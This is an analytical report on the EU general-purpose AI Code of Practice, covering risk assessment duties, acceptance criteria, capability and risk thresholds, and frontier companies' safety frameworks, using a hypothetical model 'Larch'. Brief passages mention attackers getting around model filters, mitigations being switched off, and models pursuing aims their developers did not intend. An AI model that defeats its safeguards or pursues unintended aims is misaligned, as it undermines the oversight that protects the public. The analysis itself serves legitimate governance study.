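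For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. One for Larch might begin with a criminal group looking for flaws in a grid operator's software, and another with one of the operator's employees. These scenarios are the basis for the provider's risk modelling, which describes each path from model to harm. If the provider overlooks the employee scenario, it may not test whether Larch would help an employee cause harm. Measure 3.2 partly compensates by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

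The provider combines its test results with background evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. It may express this estimate entirely in words. The chapter's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", and a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. Percentages and sums in euros are also allowed, but the chapter doesn't state when a provider must use them or what probability counts as "unlikely". The experts on Larch gave estimates from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100,000 a year. "Unlikely" would fairly describe both, so two providers could use the same word for risks that differ by a factor of 200.

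A verbal estimate can be more honest than a number nobody can defend. But since the methods must be state of the art, the AI Office could argue that verbal estimates are no longer enough once researchers can produce defensible figures. A signatory could reply that the chapter explicitly permits qualitative scores.

The provider then compares the estimates with the acceptance criteria in its Framework, which are mostly risk tiers, and applies a safety margin. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must define it in advance, so that they can't adjust it to suit a release. This restraint is limited, because the Framework need only be final two weeks before the release, and the provider can revise it later if it records what changed and why.

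If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add mitigations and repeat the cycle, or keep the model off the market. Safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get around them, but the chapter does not specify how skilled those people are or how long a filter must withstand them. It is more precise about theft. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying which attackers it must stop, and the chapter sets a minimum that engineers can design for. A provider must protect its model at least against insiders and against outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access.

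Most of the code's requirements for state-of-the-art work concern measurement. Decisions about acceptance criteria and safeguards, which most directly affect how much danger the public faces, need only be appropriate. Commitment 1 may raise that standard indirectly, because it requires the whole Framework, including the acceptance criteria, to be state of the art. The AI Office could therefore argue that a provider breaches the commitment if its criteria are far laxer than the leading ones, even if it follows its own criteria exactly.

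### Framework adequacy and Framework adherence

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check both whether their plan is good enough and whether they have followed it. To assess Framework adequacy, a provider considers whether its plan suits the risks of its models, including the ways it expects to develop and sell them over the next 12 months. To assess Framework adherence, it lists every departure from the plan since the last review, with reasons. If more departures are likely, it must also plan how to prevent them.

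Suppose the Framework for Larch requires a new attack test after every update, and staff skip it for one rushed update. The provider has failed to adhere to the Framework, even if the update proves harmless. Now suppose staff run every test on time but try only single requests, while real attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. The provider has then fully adhered to the Framework, but the Framework is inadequate.

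The provider must carry out this review every 12 months, counted from the model's release. It must act sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence has been, or will be, "materially undermined". The chapter has three examples of such grounds:

- a change in how the provider develops its models that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable;
- a serious incident or near miss, with its own model or a similar one, that suggests a risk is unacceptable;
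- a material change in the risk itself, such as a safeguard that has become less effective or a model that has gained new abilities.

Attackers got around Larch's first filter within a week, so the provider had grounds for an early review and could not wait for the annual one. But early reviews depend on the provider noticing a problem and considering it material. The provider must send the AI Office its Framework and any update within five business days of approving them internally. That duty does not cover the assessment itself, so if a review finds that nothing needs to change, the Office may not see it unless it asks for the records.

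### What moves the standard up or down

Under Recital 3, the degree of scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents, depends on the size of the risk. A provider can do less for a weak model than for Larch, and need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. By the same principle, a provider must do more for a dangerous model. One appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations, but the provider of a model that is unusually good at attacking power stations could not safely assume that 20 days are enough.

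Proportionality is partly circular, because a provider must know how large a risk is to decide how thoroughly to assess it, but learns how large it is through that assessment. Recital 7 helps by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. The recital doesn't support a provider that has found little evidence of danger because it has done little testing.

Recital 3 compares effort with risk and, unlike the British test, does not mention cost. The only explicit concession is that smaller companies get simpler ways to comply. Cost could still be relevant through the word "necessary" in the definition of appropriate, because EU courts generally treat a burden as unnecessary if a lighter one would work as well. On that reading, Larch's provider could choose the cheaper of two equally good filters, but not a worse one to save money. The Future Society's *Determining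 the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo by Eder and colleagues, supports weighing burden against effectiveness, but would accept higher costs where risks are uncertain or elevated.

Under Recital 9, signatories must interpret every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This mostly raises the standard. For example, Larch's provider might claim that two short sketches, both about lone amateurs, fulfil its duty to build scenarios. Recital 9 makes that claim hard to defend, because scenarios are supposed to reveal how real harm could happen. The recital can also lower the standard a little, because it gives a provider grounds to resist paperwork that doesn't help assess or reduce a risk.

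In EU legislation, recitals help to interpret the binding provisions but can't override them. The Code isn't legislation, but a signatory could argue that its recitals should be treated the same way. Recital 9 can rule out an unreasonable reading of "appropriate", but it doesn't specify how many scenarios to write.

### Measure 8.1 and its checklist

One measure comes with a much firmer definition. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. Companies may organise this in their own way. But the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a company, as appropriate for its risks, does all of the following:

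- assigns oversight to a board committee or a suitable independent body;
- makes senior executives who run research or products responsible for the risks these create;
- assigns support and monitoring to at least one executive who does not run those activities;
- assigns assurance to somebody such as the head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent in support.

Smaller companies can use a lighter version, with a single board member responsible for oversight, for example.

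No other measure in the chapter has a presumption like this. It is different from the presumption of conformity under the Act. CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) say the whole Code carries that presumption, but the Act does not attach it to codes of practice. A company that completes the checklist can make a strong case that it complies with Measure 8.1, but it would still have to show that it tested its models properly.

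An inspector can check most of the list against an organisation chart without knowing how to test a model. But the list also contains words such as "suitable" and "as appropriate", which lawyers have already had to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines Commitment 8 and concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that this measure most needs clarification. Its legal analysis uses three common methods: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also draws on proportionality and on *effet utile*, the principle that courts should interpret a rule so that it has a practical effect. The study relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for providers and a more detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

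The measure with a built-in checklist needs more clarification than its neighbours, which concern "appropriate resources" and a "healthy risk culture". One likely reason is that its rules are specific enough to raise questions about particular cases. A provider needs to know, for instance, whether a head of safety who also runs a small research team is separate enough from the business. A more basic limit is that meeting the checklist doesn't ensure that mitigations work. Larch's provider could have a risk committee, a chief risk officer and an audit team, and still release the model with a filter that fails within a week.

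### Is there enough guidance?

Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from around the world and found detailed structural requirements but "insufficient operational guidance" on risk assessment. This description also fits the Code, though their finding is not specifically about it. The Code requires signatories to write scenarios, estimate risks and set criteria, but gives them far less help with judging whether each is good.

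This causes practical problems for the regulator. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing using definitions that come partly from the providers' own criteria. IAPP reported that some members of the European Parliament made a related complaint in July 2025, alleging that weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation had been included in the final text.

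The drafters defend their approach by pointing first to the state of the science. Recital 6 describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence of how well risk management practices work in the real world. Soder and Prović (2025) describe the resulting dilemma in *From Code to Compliance*: very specific rules soon become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. A fixed list of tests could also have encouraged providers to stop looking for risks once they had completed it. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos praises the text as "very outcome focused", which leaves room for innovation.

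The code requires providers to keep risk at an acceptable level, but each provider defines what is acceptable, so most of what the AI Office can check directly is process. Despite this flexible wording, CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

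In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute edition of the code, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it called for regular updates and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply. Some of that work happens in a taskforce of signatories, which met in July 2026 to discuss how to implement specific measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

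The case for flexibility is strongest for tests and risk modelling, because a better method may appear next month and signatories must keep up with the state of the art. It is much weaker for the wording they use to report results. The AI Office could give "unlikely" a numerical range, or ask every provider to state its baseline in the same way, without requiring any particular test method. Larch's provider would then have to reveal whether its "unlikely" meant 1 in 500 or 1 in 100,000.

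## How much risk is acceptable, and who sets the limit?

Under the Code, the provider sets the limit. Measure 4.1 lists what the provider's acceptance criteria must contain, and Measure 4.2 forbids the provider to go ahead with a model that fails them. Neither measure states how much risk is acceptable or assigns that decision to the AI Office.

### What Measures 4.1 and 4.2 require

The text published by the European Commission requires providers to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. Providers must base the tiers on what the model can do, although they may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must lie beyond any the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, a provider may use a different kind of criterion, unless the risk is one of the four compulsory ones.

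Larch's provider might define three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model can explain known software flaws. A tier 2 model lets a small team do the work of one ten times its size. A tier 3 model can attack a power grid from start to finish without human help. Larch is in tier 2. The Framework has to outline the mitigations for each tier, perhaps a filter and identity checks for tier 2 and protection against foreign intelligence services for tier 3. It must also include the provider's estimate of when it will have a tier 3 model, and explain the assumptions behind it.

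The unreached tier forces a provider to plan for its next model, but a provider can quickly run out of unreached tiers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

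"Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety policy. The public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has three tiers for cyber offence, and the top tier describes nearly the same ability as "Critical". If Astra has reached that tier too, OpenAI needs a fourth tier to comply with Measure 4.1. The summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk "exploratory".

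When a model reaches a risk tier, the provider applies mitigations and reassesses the risk, and may then find it acceptable. The provider must justify in writing why its method ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The overall judgement matters because risks add up. If a provider accepted up to ten expected deaths a year from each of the four compulsory risks, a model with nine from each would be within every limit but would cause 36 expected deaths a year in total.

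Under the final text of Measure 4.1, only the tiers have to be measurable. Larch's provider could measure exactly which tier the model is in, and then decide by judgement alone that a tier 2 model with a filter is safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) overstates the requirement when it summarises the measure as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

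When it applies its criteria, the provider must include a safety margin that takes account of three sources of uncertainty:

- **The source of the risk** may change after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable.
- **The assessment** may be wrong. Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have proved too optimistic in the past.
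- **The mitigations** may fail because attackers get around them or switch them off.

The margin must be "appropriate", and the Code does not suggest a size.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, it must mitigate and assess them again. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its Model Report to the AI Office must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and state the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Office receives the provider's reasons but has no limit of its own to compare them with. A provider that accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a blackout and one that accepts 1 in 100,000 could both comply with Measure 4.2.

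### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Code's tiers are mainly capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold describes what may happen as a result, usually as the probability of a certain amount of harm.

In METR's example Framework, which developers can adapt, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can check this by counting how many challenges the model solves. A corresponding risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model helps somebody cause a regional blackout. No test produces that figure, so somebody has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how well its safeguards work and how quickly grid operators repair their software.

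These other factors can change the risk while the tier stays the same. Larch becomes more dangerous if its provider lets anybody download it, and less dangerous if grid operators fix the flaws it can find, but it stays in tier 2 either way. METR warns that the mitigations in its example may not be enough for their tiers, and does not believe that the example as a whole reduces risks to acceptable levels.

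One way to connect the two kinds of threshold is to work backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It treats a model below every level as acceptable, because such a model should be unable to contribute substantially to the harm. This reasoning holds only if Google DeepMind has identified all the important routes to harm and set the levels low enough. The 2026 version adds a lower set of levels for significant but not severe harm, so the company evidently no longer treats everything below the critical levels alike.

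The Code requires capability tiers but lets signatories choose whether to build risk estimates into them. Signatories must estimate each risk's probability and severity, but they do not have to state in advance what estimate would be too high.

### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic decide

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 of its framework, from 17 April, as the newest. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents, such as the compliance framework it published for SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. The policy is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic reasons about risk than of what it has promised the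 AI Office.

| Company | When risk is low enough | What somebody could measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Residual risk is "within acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | Whether a model finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help; whether one incident kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion |
| Google DeepMind | Mitigations have brought residual risk "to an acceptable level" | Whether a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
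| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe; risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Whether models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost; whether AI progress has doubled in speed |

Every entry in the right-hand column describes an ability, its effect on AI research or an amount of harm. Whether a model goes ahead depends on the words "acceptable", "appropriate", "strong", "significantly" and "justified", none of which is given a figure. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths helps define which harms count as severe, but it does not set a limit on how probable such a harm is allowed to be.

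Under Google DeepMind's rule, a risk is acceptable once mitigations have made it acceptable, which is close to circular. The company lists what it considers, including how well the mitigations work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have misused similar models. It admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

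Anthropic's test differs most from the others because it includes a model's benefits. Under this test, a model that speeds up the search for new medicines could be allowed more risk than one that writes advertisements. Measure 4.1 does not mention benefits, so it is unclear whether a signatory could rely on them. Under American nuclear law, the need for a plant's electricity does not count toward whether the plant is safe enough.

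The "strong argument" test is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead and cannot make the argument, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and an independent trust must also approve it.

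Even Anthropic's most numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. It concerns AI that greatly accelerates AI research, and one way to meet it is to "observe or expect" progress at double the previous rate. If the models' effective scale would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean about 81-fold growth, because two years' growth would fit into one. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A document dated the day before concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading. But a regulator who had only the document would have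 thought that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

The companies also express most of their safety margins in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's clearest rule is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August. This protects against tests that miss an ability, but not against safeguards that fail. Anthropic's first policy had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one.

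*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on how well they define the risk the companies will tolerate, and every company scored below 25 per cent. The review criticised the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The three current versions were published after the review, but they still depend on such words.

Verbal conclusions are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company's defences are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.4 per cent. If they mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, it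 is 2.25 per cent, more than five times as high. Both readings are fair, and a reader cannot tell which is closer to what the company believes.

### A limit in numbers

A hypothetical model that helps people develop biological weapons illustrates what a numerical risk threshold would involve. In this example, experts expect five serious attempts a year, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of success without the model and a 0.1 per cent chance with it. A successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The limit is ten extra expected deaths a year.

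1. Without the model, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.0001 × 10,000, or 5 a year.
2. With the model and no safeguards, it is 5 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 50 a year. The model therefore adds 45.
3. Safeguards stop 90 per cent of the added risk, which leaves 4.5. The model passes.
4. A threefold safety margin raises 4.5 to 13.5. The model fails.

The result changes between the last two steps although the model and its safeguards are the same. The provider could pass with the margin if its safeguards stopped 93 per cent of the added risk instead of 90 per cent, because 45 × 0.07 × 3 is 9.45. Tests might not be precise enough to distinguish 90 per cent from 93. If 20 out of 200 test attacks got through, the safeguards' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 93 per cent, even if real attackers were no better than the testers.

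The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the safety margin, so the original result is 4.5.

| Input | Original figure | Changed to | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.5 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.1% | 0.3% | 14.5 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | 100,000 | 45 |
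| Share of added risk stopped | 90% | 70% | 13.5 |

The two chances of success are the least certain. At five attempts a year and a 0.01 per cent chance each, an attack would succeed about once every 2,000 years, so no historical record could confirm the figure. Researchers can test whether a model helps people with single steps, but they can't let anyone carry out the whole attack, so they have to guess how success at the steps translates into success overall.

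The number of deaths is nearly as uncertain, because it depends on the weapon and on how quickly health authorities respond. Police and intelligence services may know something about past attempts, but the model could increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would not otherwise have tried. The share of attempts that the safeguards stop is the easiest input to study, because the provider can attack its own model as often as it likes.

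A threefold margin covers a threefold error in the number of attempts. If the estimated number of deaths were also three times too low, the true figure would be 40.5 and the margin would be far too small. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to reflect three sources of uncertainty. If all three could produce errors at once, a threefold margin divided equally among them would cover an error of only about 1.4 times in each.

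Whether a model is within the limit can also depend on whether the limit is set in expected deaths or in the frequency of large accidents. After safeguards, this model adds about a 1 in 2,200 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 4.5 expected deaths a year, well within the limit of ten. But the attack is more than twice as likely as the 1 in 5,000 a year that HSE allows for an industrial accident that kills 50.

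### Where a regulator could get a figure

In SB 53, California legislators used more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage to define catastrophic risk, and OpenAI adopted these numbers in its framework. The numbers specify only the severity of harm, so somebody would have to add a maximum probability to turn them into a risk threshold.

Existing limits differ widely in how many deaths they allow. HSE's criterion of a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of 50 deaths amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year from one site. HSE's limit on individual risk, applied to the whole EU population, would allow about 45,000 deaths a year. The limit of ten in the example lies between the two, but this arithmetic does not show that it is right.

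A regulator would also have to decide what the limit covers. If 15 providers each sell two models, and each model may add ten expected deaths a year, the total is 300. Aviation regulators began with a total for the whole aircraft and divided it among possible failures. No AI provider can divide an industry-wide total among providers in the same way, because it does not know its competitors' risks and has no authority to allocate shares.

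The regulator could choose the risk threshold once and translate it into a limit on uplift. In the example, with safeguards that stop 90 per cent and a threefold margin, the model stays within the limit if it raises an attacker's chance of success no more than about 7.7 times. The model raises it tenfold, so it fails. Testers could then concentrate on uplift instead of measuring expected deaths, and the regulator would be responsible for the assumptions about attempts and deaths. Those assumptions might be wrong, but every provider would use the same ones.

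Anthropic's policy is more specific about who should judge safety than about any numerical limit. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for it, including risk assessment requirements, outside testing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would need a measure of speed, and Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is one candidate, although the company describes it as difficult to put into practice.

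### Should the provider or the regulator choose?

The main objection to letting providers choose is that they gain from a lenient limit while other people bear most of the risk. CSET remarks that commercial interests could get in the way of caution. Safety measures can be expensive. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs.

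Some limits have loosened. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it announced that it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same update as "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks sufficiently. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can require better safeguards and also release more dangerous models.

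Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced these promises with the current tests. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but it also supports setting a limit that binds all developers.

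Defenders of provider-set limits can point to companies that have held back when no law required it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra's cyber abilities before it was sure of them. Changing a limit can also be an honest response to new evidence. For example, Anthropic found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

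These are real points in the companies' favour, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Martino Lena argues similarly, about other decisions by the same companies, that good faith and commercial incentives may happen to favour safety, but are then substituting for a regulator. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that when companies revise their limits, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening unless the changes are recorded and justified. The Code requires such a record, but signatories have to send it only to the AI Office.

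The second complaint is that limits set by providers can't be compared. One company asks whether residual risk is acceptable and another asks whether the benefits justify it, so the AI Office can't rank them even if both answer honestly. Providers could still measure risk in a common unit, though some might object that a uniform test would hide differences in their models, customers and safeguards. For example, two providers could estimate the yearly probability of the same kind of blackout even if one of them sells only to grid operators.

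Martino Lena proposes a less ambitious remedy. The AI Office would publish a list of the points at which providers make value judgements, and each provider would state its choice at every point and the principles behind it. The Office could then see which companies are consistently more lenient or strict than the rest, without forbidding lenient choices. She thinks it is over-optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast.

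One argument against regulator-set limits is that nobody has reliable figures for most of the inputs in the biological example, and a regulator that fixed a limit of ten deaths could end up with estimates adjusted to fall just below it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

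Providers lack the same data, though, and have to make the same guesses. The missing data are a strong reason for wide safety margins and frequent revision, but a weak reason to prefer the provider's guess, except on questions about the model itself, where the provider knows more.

The objection that a regulator lacks political legitimacy is harder to answer. A limit on expected deaths is a decision about how much danger people should bear for the sake of a technology, and it is doubtful whether officials or appointed experts should make it alone. Nobody elected the drafters of the Code, for example. A single EU limit would also have to cover countries with different attitudes to risk. However, the objection about legitimacy applies at least as strongly to company executives, who answer to shareholders and, in Anthropic's case, partly to a trust.

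The EU's legislators could make the decision, as British ministers did for the plants on Canvey Island. They could set the limit themselves or tell the Commission how to set it. They would need published evidence, but the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only in limited circumstances. Signatories send their full justifications for accepting a risk to the AI Office.

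## Can a new model pass by comparison with an older one?

Providers often release smaller, cheaper or slightly improved versions of a model, and it would be wasteful to argue the whole case for acceptable risk again each time. Appendix 2 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, therefore relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market.

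The third draft had a category of "safely derived models". In a template for that draft, METR described these as minor modifications of a model the developer had already assessed. In comments titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicate work. The final text doesn't require the new model to be derived from the old one.

### How the comparison works

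The older model is called a "safe reference model". To qualify, it must meet all of these conditions:

- Its provider either put it on the market before the publication of the Safety and Security chapter, or took it through the full cycle of assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. Another company's model qualifies if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model).
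- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference, one systemic risk at a time. It must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference on "light-weight" benchmarks (quick standard tests), both in general ability and in abilities relevant to the risk. The signatory must also know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

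Suppose Larch's provider has assessed Larch in full and now wants to sell Larch Mini, a smaller version. Larch Mini might pass by comparison with Larch on the risk of cyberattacks, but not on the risk of harmful manipulation if the provider has trained it to be more persuasive than Larch.

For a risk where Larch Mini qualifies, the provider need not have outside evaluators test the model before release, nor give independent evaluators free access to it afterwards. The provider can also skip the public summary of the Model Report. If Larch Mini qualifies for every identified risk, the provider need not update that report every six months.

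The provider still has to write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it. No exemption explicitly covers the provider's own tests, although METR's example Framework assumes that "lighter-touch evaluations" are enough for such models. Appendix 2 gives that assumption some support, since it mentions "reduced" parts of the assessment, but it doesn't list them.

If Larch stops being a safe reference, perhaps because attackers have used it to cause a blackout, the provider has six months to find another reference for Larch Mini or do everything it skipped. Other duties apply sooner. A serious incident with a similar model, which by definition includes a reference model, is a ground for updating Larch Mini's own Model Report within a reasonable time, and the update requires a new full assessment. If that assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withdraw Larch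 Mini without waiting for the six months to end.

### References older than the Code

Models that never went through the Code's process can meet the first condition. METR gives the cut-off date as 10 July 2025. On that day, the chairs who had drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three can therefore serve as references if they meet the other conditions.

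Claude 4 Opus shows why those other conditions matter. METR notes that Anthropic, as a precaution, treated the model as possibly having reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. A model that has reached that threshold may still be acceptably safe with strong safeguards, but a new model with the same ability and weaker safeguards would not be similarly safe.

The main limit on this clause is that it applies only if there are no reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable. This limit is weak if the provider tested the old model very little, because little testing produces few grounds for concern. Appendix 2 partly corrects for this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when information about the old model is lacking, so a provider that knows little about its old model should find it harder to use as a reference.

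The clause also matters less each year. A leading model of late 2026 would outscore anything from before July 2025, so it would fail the comparison. The clause is now useful mainly for small, cheap models.

### Ten small steps

When each new model is compared with the one before it, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose Larch scores 60 per cent on a test of attack skills, and each of ten successors scores 2 per cent higher than the one before. Suppose also that the score equals the chance that the model gets an attacker through one step of an attack, and that causing a blackout takes ten independent steps.

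| Model | Score | Gain on previous model | Gain on Larch | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 60.0% | – | – | 0.6% |
| First successor | 61.2% | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Fifth successor | 66.2% | 2% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Tenth successor | 73.1% | 2% | 22% | 4.4% |

Each release makes a complete attack about a fifth more likely, so ten releases make it seven times more likely, even though a provider might call each increase immaterial.

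The measured gain will soon be hard to call minor if the provider has to compare every successor with Larch, but it will never exceed 2 per cent if the provider can compare each one with its immediate predecessor.

The wording of Appendix 2.1 supports the stricter rule, though not conclusively. A reference model must have "completed" the full assessment process unless it predates the Code. The first successor skipped outside testing. The end of Appendix 2.2 describes such omissions as "exempted" parts of the process, which the provider must complete if the successor's own reference model loses that status. On this reading, the first successor has not completed the process, so it can't be a reference model.

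The provider could reply that Measure 1.2 requires every model to go through the full process before release, with no exception for similar models. On that view, the first successor completed the process as it applied to that model. It also has a Model Report and a finding that its risks are acceptable, so it can be the reference for the second successor, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor.

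The stricter reading is better because it gives "completed" the same meaning in both places and because Recital 9 calls for interpretations that serve the assessment of risk. But the text is ambiguous enough that a provider could rely on the other reading in good faith until the AI Office rules it out.

Appendix 2.2 also contains two allowances that make small steps easier. One lets scores exceed the reference "within a negligible margin of error". On a test with 500 questions, chance alone can move a score of 60 per cent by about four points either way, which would hide the first successor's gain of 1.2 points. Detecting a gain that small would take roughly 13,000 questions, though 500 would easily reveal the 13-point gap between Larch and the tenth successor. But four points is hardly negligible, and the required safety margin has to cover measurement error, so a provider should not be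 able to pass by choosing a short, noisy test.

The second allowance lets a signatory disregard "minor increases" in ability that cause no material increase in risk. A gain of 2 per cent could qualify, and the Code doesn't limit the total gain across a chain of models. The acceptance criteria provide some protection because they stay the same when the reference model changes. A successor that reached tier 3 would fail them, but one that became much more dangerous within tier 2 might not.

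A regular review would catch what the other checks miss. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed. A series of small improvements might never trigger that analysis, but the policy also requires a Risk Report on all the company's public models every three to six months. The Code similarly requires an update every six months on a signatory's most capable models, but exempts those that are similarly safe. The tenth successor could therefore be its provider's most capable model and still be exempt.

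### The record of medical devices

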